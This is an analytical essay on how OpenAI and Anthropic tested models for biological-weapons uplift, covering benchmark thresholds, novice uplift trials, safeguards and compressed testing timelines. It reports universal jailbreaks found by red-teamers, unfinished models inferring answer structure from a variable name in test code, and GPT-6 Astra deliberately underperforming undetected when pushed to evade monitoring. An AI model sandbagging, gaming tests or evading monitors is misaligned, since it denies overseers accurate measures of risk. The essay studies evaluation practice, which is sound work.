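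The tacit knowledge test covered things that people usually learn only by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. OpenAI made it with Gryphon Scientific and kept the questions private. A version of o1-preview without safety training scored 69.1%, and a version with it scored 66.7%, the same as GPT-4o. OpenAI described the first result as a "non-trivial" improvement on GPT-4o, though Righetti thought 2.4 points looked pretty trivial. More importantly, OpenAI gave no score for human experts. Well-known question sets often contain many flawed questions, and Righetti suggested that if this one did too, 69% might already be as good as an expert's score.

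o1-preview did fall short of experts on Cloning Scenarios, a set of intricate planning problems in molecular biology that typically take an expert 10 to 60 minutes each. It scored 39.4%, compared with 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. But the test was designed to measure whether models could assist professional researchers. Some routes to a weapon would not involve that kind of research, so a model could fail the test and still be very useful to a novice.

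The cloning result was also imprecise. OpenAI used only 33 questions, so a score of 39.4% means 13 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 56%. Righetti wondered whether the measurement had gone wrong, because four of the five model versions scored exactly 39.4%. Ties are common on such a short test, where each question is worth about three percentage points, so the identical scores are a little less strange than they look.

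Righetti also doubted that the scores reflected the models' best performance. Experts could use specialist software and break a cloning problem into parts, while o1-preview had to answer in one go. But when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models such tools, their cloning scores showed no clear change, which somewhat weakens his argument.

Righetti's more worrying example concerned GPT-4o. By his reading of OpenAI's published results, novices scored 20–30% on long written questions about biological threats with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet scored only 30–50%. GPT-4o answering alone seemed to score close to zero, though Righetti warned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the grading between the tests. The novices' gain is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's low rating, which was meant for models about as useful as a search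 engine. If the figures are comparable, a model's score on its own can also greatly understate what a person could do with it. Zhang and colleagues later found the opposite pattern, with models often scoring higher alone than people did when using them.

Most of the scores came from a version of o1-preview that was still in training. OpenAI wrote that the final model showed "slight further improvements" on several tests. Its ProtocolQA score rose from 73.1% to 81%, which moved it from below the experts' score to above it. Its success rate on the easiest set of cybersecurity tasks rose from 26.7% to 43%. Testing a near-final model is reasonable if it fails by such a wide margin that a few extra points won't matter. This one did not fail by that much, and OpenAI did not report the final model's scores on the other two biology tests.

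The creator of BioLP-Bench, another test of the same skill, replied to Righetti with a different worry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 48% and 53%, but GPT-4o scored more than twice as high on BioLP-Bench, 17% against 7.1%. If the tests measure the same ability, the gap between the two models should not differ so much from one test to the other.

Righetti said that he could not tell whether o1-preview deserved a high rating, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could either. He also praised OpenAI for publishing enough detail for an outsider to check. His conclusion seems right. Without the three tests, OpenAI is left with its general belief that laboratory skill is a serious barrier for novices. That belief was plausible, and later laboratory trials would test it directly, but OpenAI's tests of o1-preview did little to support it.

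### From "cannot replace" to "on the cusp"

OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024 and rated it medium, repeating its earlier sentence about laboratory skills. OpenAI (2024) filled several of the gaps that Righetti had found. It reported that the median expert scored 57% on the tacit knowledge test, which all the models beat, and that a consensus of experts scored 80%. Eight weeks later, in the card for a smaller model called o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) added that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and that every model but one had beaten that too. The score OpenAI had published for o1-preview in September was therefore higher than those of about four in five experts. This was evidence of considerable knowledge, but readers could not tell at the time because OpenAI had published the score without a baseline.

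OpenAI also changed the tests. It no longer listed Cloning Scenarios, and it rewrote ProtocolQA so that models had to compose an answer instead of choosing one. Nineteen scientists with doctorates provided a new baseline, with a median score of 42%, and all the models scored lower. As OpenAI pointed out, the new version was more realistic, but it was also harder, which makes a model's failure on it less reassuring. A model that scores 28% may still greatly help someone who would score 5% alone, but OpenAI published no score for novices.

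A model could also be rated high for helping with new kinds of weapon. To test this, OpenAI had outside specialists assess 34 scenarios with a version of o1 that lacked safety training. They rated 22 medium, 12 low and none high. These assessments support the medium rating better than the question sets do, because the specialists judged the model directly against the framework's definitions.

The December card had the same weakness as its predecessor, since OpenAI again ran the biological tests on a near-final version of the model. OpenAI argued that the results still applied because the later changes mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formatted answers. Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card's tests were largely not of the model OpenAI had released, and reported that the company did not give a substantive reply to his questions. US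 AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, did their own testing before the release, including on biology, but OpenAI left it out of the card.

OpenAI's wording then began to change. In January 2025 it wrote that novices needed skills that o3-mini "cannot yet replace", where it had previously written "cannot replace". In February it released deep research, which used an early version of the model o3 to browse the web and write long reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) again gave a medium rating, but the summary no longer mentioned laboratory skills. Instead OpenAI wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to gain this ability in the near future and said it was investing more in safeguards.

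By this point, most of the test results were no longer reassuring. Deep research beat the expert score on BioLP-Bench, and every model scored above the human average on a set of virology questions. OpenAI described the long written questions as close to saturation, meaning that models scored too high for the test to distinguish between them. The main exception was the rewritten ProtocolQA, on which the released version of deep research scored 27% or 28%, depending on whether it could browse the web.

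OpenAI has a reasonable defence for not treating "on the cusp" as a trigger for the rule, even though the framework covered models that it merely forecast would reach high. The framework required safeguards to be in place by the time a model reached high, and the February forecast was about future models.

In April OpenAI released o3, its first model under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2025) stated only that the Safety Advisory Group had found that o3 did not reach the high level, and did not rate the model medium. o3 soon scored about twice as well as expert virologists on SecureBio's test. OpenAI later wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the high level.

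A model could improve a great deal and still be rated Medium, because the rating covered everything from modest help for experts to almost enough help for novices. The unchanged rating is therefore not suspicious in itself. OpenAI also volunteered the warning in February, which a company trying to hide danger would be unlikely to do. But it did not explain why the evidence placed these models just below the upper limit of Medium instead of just above it.

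### Stein-Perlman's objection

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it concluded that o3 lacked dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI had reported four biological tests for o3. It described one as nearly saturated, and o3 matched or substantially beat experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous capabilities, and certainly did not rule them out. OpenAI also did not explain how it translated scores into uplift, or what result would have changed its conclusion.

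The last point is the most serious, because a developer that names no such result in advance can explain away any score, perhaps sincerely, by citing something the test didn't measure.

OpenAI had cut-offs of a kind, called "indicators", that linked test results to risk levels. When a model met or approached one, the Safety Advisory Group looked more closely. One may appear in the o3-mini card, where OpenAI noted that the model had either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or exceeded 20% on four stages of the long written questions. That reads like a criterion set beforehand, but OpenAI did not say which rating meeting it would suggest, and o3-mini stayed at medium.

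A developer might reasonably decline to base a rating on a single score, because question sets contain errors, models may have seen the answers in training, and a panel of experts can consider things that a score leaves out. OpenAI could still have published the indicators along with its reasons for overriding them. It could also have described the kind of evidence that would justify a "high" rating, such as a given success rate among novices in a laboratory study.

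Stein-Perlman made similar criticisms of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He also doubted that test results influenced companies' decisions much. The cards don't show whether they did at OpenAI, because the company published only the outcome of the panel's discussions.

### How long the testing took

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

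OpenAI disputed part of this. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but recognised that the launch had been stressful and would allow more time in future. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them but conceded that this was "just not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version the team had already tested. This fallback was a real safeguard, and it makes the story less damning than the party suggests. Employees had also expected GPT-4o to pass.

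A similar story appeared in April 2025, days before the release of o3. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cited a Financial Times finding that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quoted a current tester who called the change "reckless". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* said the complaint covered both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated framework.

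OpenAI's system cards partly support these accounts. METR, a non-profit that tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own, received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and tested it until 9 September, three days before the release. It found that small adjustments substantially improved the model's performance, and it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. For o3, METR had 15 days to test earlier versions of the model. Limited testing time is also a problem for biology tests, although METR's work did not cover biology. Testers who run out of time usually underestimate what a model can do, so a short deadline biases results towards a finding that the model is safe.

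Deadlines also affect which tests a developer can use, because a laboratory trial with novices takes months. OpenAI's framework required it to rate a model before release, but it could do so without waiting for the most relevant test.

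## OpenAI's "high" rating, from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released o1 and o3 after arguing that neither could give a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. In July 2025 it stopped relying on that argument, treated ChatGPT agent as "high" for biological and chemical risk, and released it with stronger safeguards. It did the same with GPT-5 the following month, and with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. The difficult judgements were now whether the safeguards were good enough and whether a model had reached the next level, "critical".

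### What the 2025 framework changed

OpenAI had prepared for this in April 2025 with a second version of its Preparedness Framework. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said that safety would increasingly depend on "having the right real-world safeguards in place".

The new version dropped the low and medium ratings, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. A model is now rated high if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model is rated critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a threat without human help once connected to the right equipment.

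OpenAI measures this assistance against the tools available in 2021. This is stricter than a comparison with today's tools, which include last year's AI models. Under that comparison, each new model might add only a little to the one before, so that none ever counted as high.

Another change loosened the criteria for a high rating. Helping an expert develop a new kind of threat was previously enough, but it now counts only at the critical level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous.

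OpenAI also dropped its ban on releasing a model still rated high after safeguards. The rating now describes only what the model can do, and OpenAI can release a high model if it protects the model against theft and its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI could have rated a well-protected model medium under the old rule and released it. But the old rule at least tied the decision to a written definition of medium. OpenAI has given no figure for how much risk may remain under the new rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, said it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. It also pointed out that the definition of high does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

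Under the framework, every new model takes a set of automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI sets beforehand. If the model stays below these thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it isn't high. If it crosses them, the group can either rate it high or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory trial. This procedure leans towards lower ratings, because a low score can settle the matter without further research, while a high score may prompt research that could overturn it. However, OpenAI has so far acted cautiously when the scores were high.

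The most controversial addition lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high or critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

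This clause has a sensible rationale, since if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding its own. But the limit on the adjustment is weak, because OpenAI need only keep stronger safeguards than the developer it cites, which may have almost none. Several companies with similar clauses could each lower their standards in turn and still follow the rule. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI argued that the product's safeguards were good enough on their own, and did not rely on the clause.

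### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent could browse websites, run code and write long research reports. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the model as "high" although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

The test scores alone do not explain the change. On virology troubleshooting, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. On the tacit knowledge test, the agent and the models OpenAI compared it with all scored above the 80th-percentile expert but below the consensus of experts. The agent had the best result on the written version of ProtocolQA, but it scored below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3 on that test, just above the median expert, but lowered that score after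 removing more answers the model could have found online.

OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold, and that several small improvements could together bring a model to it. This is a good reason for caution, but it also makes o3's rating three months earlier look more doubtful, because the two models differed so little on these tests. OpenAI had been building the safeguards for more than a year, and outsiders can't tell how much the new rating reflected a more capable model and how much it reflected the safeguards being ready.

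People who used the agent found more of a difference from o3 than the question sets showed. SecureBio tested a version without the usual refusals and judged it about equal to o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of this kind, which SecureBio had chosen partly because o3 usually failed them, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. With only ten questions, a model no better than o3 would do that well about one time in 20. Partway through the testing, the agent also began giving hurried answers, which pulled its scores on two other tests below o3's.

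OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could significantly help users, particularly graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought undergraduates would still lack practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. They were most concerned about a resourceful novice who kept trying. This evidence about novices is mixed, and OpenAI's wording described it fairly.

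### A trial with novices

OpenAI also ran an uplift trial with novices, who were contractors trained in technical fields other than biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on biological threats, one with the internet but no language model and one with ChatGPT agent. The contractors used the product much as customers would, and OpenAI presented the trial as a test of its safeguards. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards.

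| | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First topic | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Second topic | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The statistics were better than those in the GPT-4 study. OpenAI defined a "large" effect in advance as 0.6 standard deviations and tested whether the agent's effect exceeded that, rather than whether it exceeded zero. The p-values for the two topics were 0.95 and 0.99. Testing whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, so the data are evidence that it was, though the evidence is borderline for the first topic.

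But 0.6 is a generous limit, because an effect of that size would put the average person with the agent ahead of about 73% of people without it. On the first topic, the 95% interval for the agent's effect runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15. The trial ruled out a large effect on quiz scores but not a moderate one.

OpenAI was careful at first, writing that the agent "did not have a large effect". Later in the same document, when explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable, it wrote that "novices were unable to gain significant uplift". A reader could easily take this to mean that the agent made no difference, which the trial had not shown.

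### Whether the safeguards were enough

Once OpenAI accepted a high rating, its case for release depended on its safeguards. It trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers to other risky biology questions. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked those for dangerous content. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for accounts to ban.

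OpenAI published test results for each layer. The model alone responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from specialists trying to defeat it, up from 77.9% for the earlier model o4-mini. The second monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test. If these two layers failed independently, about 2% of such attempts would get past both. This figure is only a rough guide, because the two tests used different prompts and a trick that defeats one layer may well help to defeat the other.

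Outside testers found weaknesses before the release. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many different requests, and OpenAI patched all of them. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that the content was allowed. The testing company FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities but thought the agent was more resistant than other models it had tested similarly.

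OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover additional universal jailbreaks after release. It considered the risk sufficiently minimised because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried might lose their accounts, and an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice. This is a reasonable argument for a model that runs on OpenAI's own computers, but it depends on continued monitoring and enforcement, which outsiders can check much less easily than a test score.

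### The open-weight exception

None of these safeguards would work for a model whose weights anyone could download, because a user could run it without OpenAI's classifiers and retrain it to remove its refusals. In practice, a high rating would still have barred the release of such a model.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Under its framework, releasing a model's weights can require new tests, and testers should fine-tune (further train) the model as an attacker might. OpenAI did this with the larger gpt-oss model, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned version did not reach the "high" rating. OpenAI reported that this version performed below o3, and that at least one existing open model came close to matching it on most of the biological tests. Outside experts reviewed the method before the release and recommended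 changes, some of which OpenAI adopted.

Deliberately retraining a model to be dangerous is a demanding test, and it addresses the complaint that developers do not try hard enough to find a model's best performance. But the comparison with o3 is only as reassuring as o3's own rating, which OpenAI had never properly explained. A few weeks earlier, when OpenAI was unsure about ChatGPT agent, it had rated the model "high" as a precaution and accepted the need for stronger safeguards. The same precaution would have prevented the release of gpt-oss altogether. Gpt-oss was the case in which OpenAI had the most to lose from a high rating and could do the least to correct a mistake, though that does not show that the finding was wrong.

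### GPT-6 Astra and the published thresholds

The *GPT-5 System Card* applied the high rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5 "similarly to ChatGPT agent". Just over a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gave the indicative threshold for each of four biological tests. This helps answer Stein-Perlman's complaint about o3 that outsiders could not see what score would matter.

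| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

TroubleshootingBench tests whether a model can correct mistakes in laboratory procedures that experts wrote from their own practice and that are not available online. Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as high.

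The last column gives an upper limit, since it assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly. On the tacit knowledge test, this assumption raises the score from 63.3% (38 of 60 questions), which is below the threshold, to 90% (54 of 60), which is above it. Astra therefore declined to fully answer about 16 questions. If those are left out, it got 38 of 44 right, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. OpenAI's method errs towards a higher rating, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. However, the framework calls for tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, and a test on which the model declines about a quarter of the questions is a poor measure of what it knows.

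OpenAI's thresholds are less consistent than they look. It used the score of an expert at the 80th percentile for the virology test and TroubleshootingBench, but the much higher consensus score for tacit knowledge. All the models it compared in July 2025 had beaten the 80th-percentile score on the tacit knowledge test and none had reached the consensus score, so the choice between the two would have determined whether they reached the threshold. OpenAI also described 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score in 2025, but as their 80th-percentile score in 2026. And o3 scored 43.8% on SecureBio's virology test, well above the 31% that OpenAI now treats as a warning. One such score wouldn't have required a high rating, but it adds to the doubt about the decision on o3.

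In September 2026, OpenAI still left open the possibility of a lower rating, writing that further laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It was also considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra had passed, because they may be saturated. Retiring them is reasonable if OpenAI replaces them with something informative. Otherwise, the only evidence left from the four tests would be a virology score far above the experts' and a ProtocolQA score below theirs.

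### The critical threshold

Once a model is rated high, only a critical rating could still affect its release. To assess Astra for that rating, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new. The tests used unpublished experimental results or specialist data, and measured how well the model could predict what researchers had found in the laboratory. Astra fell short of all four thresholds. It came closest on the one test OpenAI had used before, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On two of the new tests, its best scores were 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 and 0.45 against 0.75. On the third, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40.

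This is another rule-out argument, and it is partly sound. OpenAI argued that one of the tasks was more constrained than designing something new, so a model that did badly on it probably lacked the more dangerous ability. But nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI called its thresholds preliminary, said they were hard to set for the three new tests, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The definition of "critical" also concerns what an expert could do with the model's help, whereas these tests scored the model working without an expert.

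One of the tests that OpenAI was replacing had a flaw that could make its scores misleading. The model had to find the correct option among five, and it wasn't supposed to know that only one was correct. Some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a variable name in the test's software. To its credit, OpenAI published the flaw.

Even a critical rating might not have prevented release. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra met the critical definition for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which is almost the same as the April 2025 definition. OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply with its new safeguards, then released the model. Its biology definitions in September 2026 also closely followed those of April 2025. By then, a high or critical rating determined which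 safeguards a hosted model needed, not whether customers could use it.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026, and again rated the model high for biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the model's scores had fallen slightly on the tests for a high rating and improved a little overall on the tests for a critical one. Mowshowitz thought the model probably didn't deserve a critical rating but was "not so confident" of that.

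A finding below critical is open to doubt partly because it depends on low scores, which show the limits of a model's ability only if it performed as well as it could. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. There is no evidence that either model held back on the biological tests. Mowshowitz worried about the possibility, but more as a general problem than because of these scores.

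Some of the new evidence for the rating had other limits. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks. That is acceptable for an exploratory test, but no score could have counted against the release. OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of the model without safeguards would come up with new threats. They reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. This is reassuring, but the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. The critical threshold concerns what a real expert could achieve, and an expert would give the model much better instructions.

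SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model scored about 61% on the virology test, about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. It also did better than GPT-6 Astra on one other knowledge test, but worse on two. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in what the model could do, which supports OpenAI's decision to leave the rating unchanged.

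The problem was in the safeguards. A SecureBio test measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that companies make on DNA orders. With the external classifiers switched off, earlier models had refused every request on this test, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. The full product still blocked every request. The weakness mattered because some approved customers may use the model without the classifiers, and other people may find ways around them.

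OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new model refused every test request with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The process worked as it should, since outside testing found a serious fault and OpenAI corrected it in time. But SecureBio had only a week with the corrected model, and a perfect score on the test that revealed the fault is weaker evidence of how the model handles other kinds of dangerous requests.

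## Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model, two months before OpenAI first treated a model as "high" for biological risk. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, though the company had not concluded that it could.

Before Claude Opus 4, every Claude model had run under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a baseline that included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights against opportunistic thieves. The next level, ASL-3, required defences that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop most attackers, including terrorists and organised criminals, from stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 for any model that could "significantly help" people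 with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

The policy also required Anthropic to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. At least on paper, this made unresolved doubt a reason for safeguards, whereas OpenAI's framework lets its advisers respond to a worrying score by asking for more research.

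### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under ASL-2. Before the release, it twice ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, once with its own employees and once with outside participants. Each person had 12 hours, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported that the outside participants averaged 24% with the internet alone and 50% with the model, while its employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both trials, people with the model scored about 2.1 times as high as those without it.

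Anthropic had preregistered that an average of 80% in the group using the model would indicate that ASL-3 was necessary. It also had two cut-offs from a separate threat analysis: a fivefold uplift in a real-world trial would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were below all three figures.

Anthropic gave more weight to the mistakes in the plans. One employee using the model scored 91%, but even the best plan contained errors that would have made it fail. Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the model and found it sometimes more accurate than its predecessor, but still prone to such errors.

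The automated tests were less reassuring. On a long virology task, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3 and a score above 80% would establish it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, between the two. It had also exceeded the human baseline on SecureBio's virology test, and Anthropic declared that it could no longer use LAB-Bench, the public collection that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, to rule anything out. Only one question set still produced a reassuring result. The model did better than experts on 17 of its 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27.

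Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. In the same month, OpenAI described its own models as "on the cusp". Anthropic's two statements are consistent if it expected a large improvement from one model to the next, and Claude Opus 4 was a large improvement.

### The May 2025 decision

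Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, along with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. For its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic repeated the planning trial with outside participants in groups of eight to ten.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

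The 38-point gap between the Opus 4 group and the internet group is much too large for luck to be a good explanation, even with so few people. In this respect the trial was far more informative than OpenAI's GPT-4 study. But every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic kept the same cut-offs for the ratio. Claude Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the published cut-off of 2.8, which put it in the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the cut-off to rule out the need for ASL-3.

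The statistics support that decision, because the 95% interval for the ratio includes 2.8. Anthropic did not explain what its ± figures meant, but the interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7 if they are standard deviations and from roughly 1.4 to 4.4 if they are margins of error. But the same argument would have cast doubt on the February decision. If the groups were about the same size then, the interval from each of the two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taken separately, also extended past 2.8. Anthropic accepted an estimate below 2.8 as reassuring in February but wanted a larger margin in May.

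Several other tests influenced the decision. The virology scores below allow each model five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% establishes it | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| SecureBio's virology test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
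| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Near it on some | Reached on three |

The score of 83% on the first virology task is above Anthropic's threshold for establishing that a model needs ASL-3. Anthropic wrote only that the virology results increased its concern. It could reasonably have wanted more than one automated task before declaring the threshold crossed, but saying it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3 was mild given the evidence.

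Human testers were also more worried than before. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, although they thought the model's errors would still cause many attackers to fail. Several outside partners said Claude Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. The main evidence against an increase in risk was that the model did no better than its predecessor on the knowledge questions. Anthropic considered the human grading of those answers unreliable. For example, its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 17 in the February card and 18 in the May card.

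Anthropic's procedure had some safeguards against wishful thinking. The company tested versions from different points in training, including some without safety training, and gave its decision-makers the highest score any version achieved. One internal team wrote the assessment and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, had final authority, so no outsider could overrule them.

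Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, credits only Anthropic with running a human uplift trial. Ho and Berg noted that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini, which they considered about as capable as Claude Opus 4, would have done in Anthropic's trial.

### A threshold out of reach

Suppose a test scores plans from 0 to 100%, and a control group with only the internet averages 25%. If everyone who had the model wrote a perfect plan, their average would be four times as high, so a fivefold uplift would be impossible, however dangerous the model. The largest possible ratio is 100% divided by the control group's score, so a fivefold threshold can be reached only if the control group scores 20% or less.

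Unless Deloitte's rubric allowed scores above 100%, no result in the Opus 4 trial could have reached the fivefold cut-off. The same was true in February, when the control groups' scores limited the ratio to about 4.2 for the outside participants and 3.7 for the employees.

The May card also mentioned an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. If it meant a gain of 80 percentage points, the Opus 4 group would have needed to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggested that it might mean the gain divided by the score with the model:

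(score with model − score without) / score with model = 1 − 1/U

This equals 0.8 when U is exactly 5, so on that definition the alternative repeats the fivefold cut-off and is equally impossible to reach. Anthropic may instead have meant an average score of 80%, which would make more sense and is the figure it had preregistered in February. A model could reach that score, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.2. People using Claude Opus 4 fell 17 points short of it.

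So the cut-off that mattered in practice was 2.8, which corresponded to a score of 70%. No model could reach the cut-off for significant risk, because the scale stopped at four. Anthropic did not use that higher cut-off to argue that Claude Opus 4 was safe. But a developer could have truthfully reported that its model was at only half the level of significant risk, and few readers would have noticed that the level was impossible to reach.

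The problem seems to have started when Anthropic borrowed the ratios from its analysis of real attacks. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds without a model, a fivefold uplift means five in a hundred succeed, and the rate could still rise much further. Anthropic applied similar ratios to written plans "in order to be conservative", since a written exercise leaves out many of the difficulties of a real attempt. But average marks and success rates behave differently. If an attack has three independent steps, and the trial scores are treated as the chance of getting each step right, the chance of getting all three right would rise from 0.25³, or 1.6%, to 0.63³, or 25%. A 2.5-fold improvement in marks would then mean a sixteenfold increase in success, though practical obstacles that a model can't help with would lower that figure. The ratio of average marks is therefore a poor guide to the ratio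 of successful attacks, and there is no reason to assume that it is conservative.

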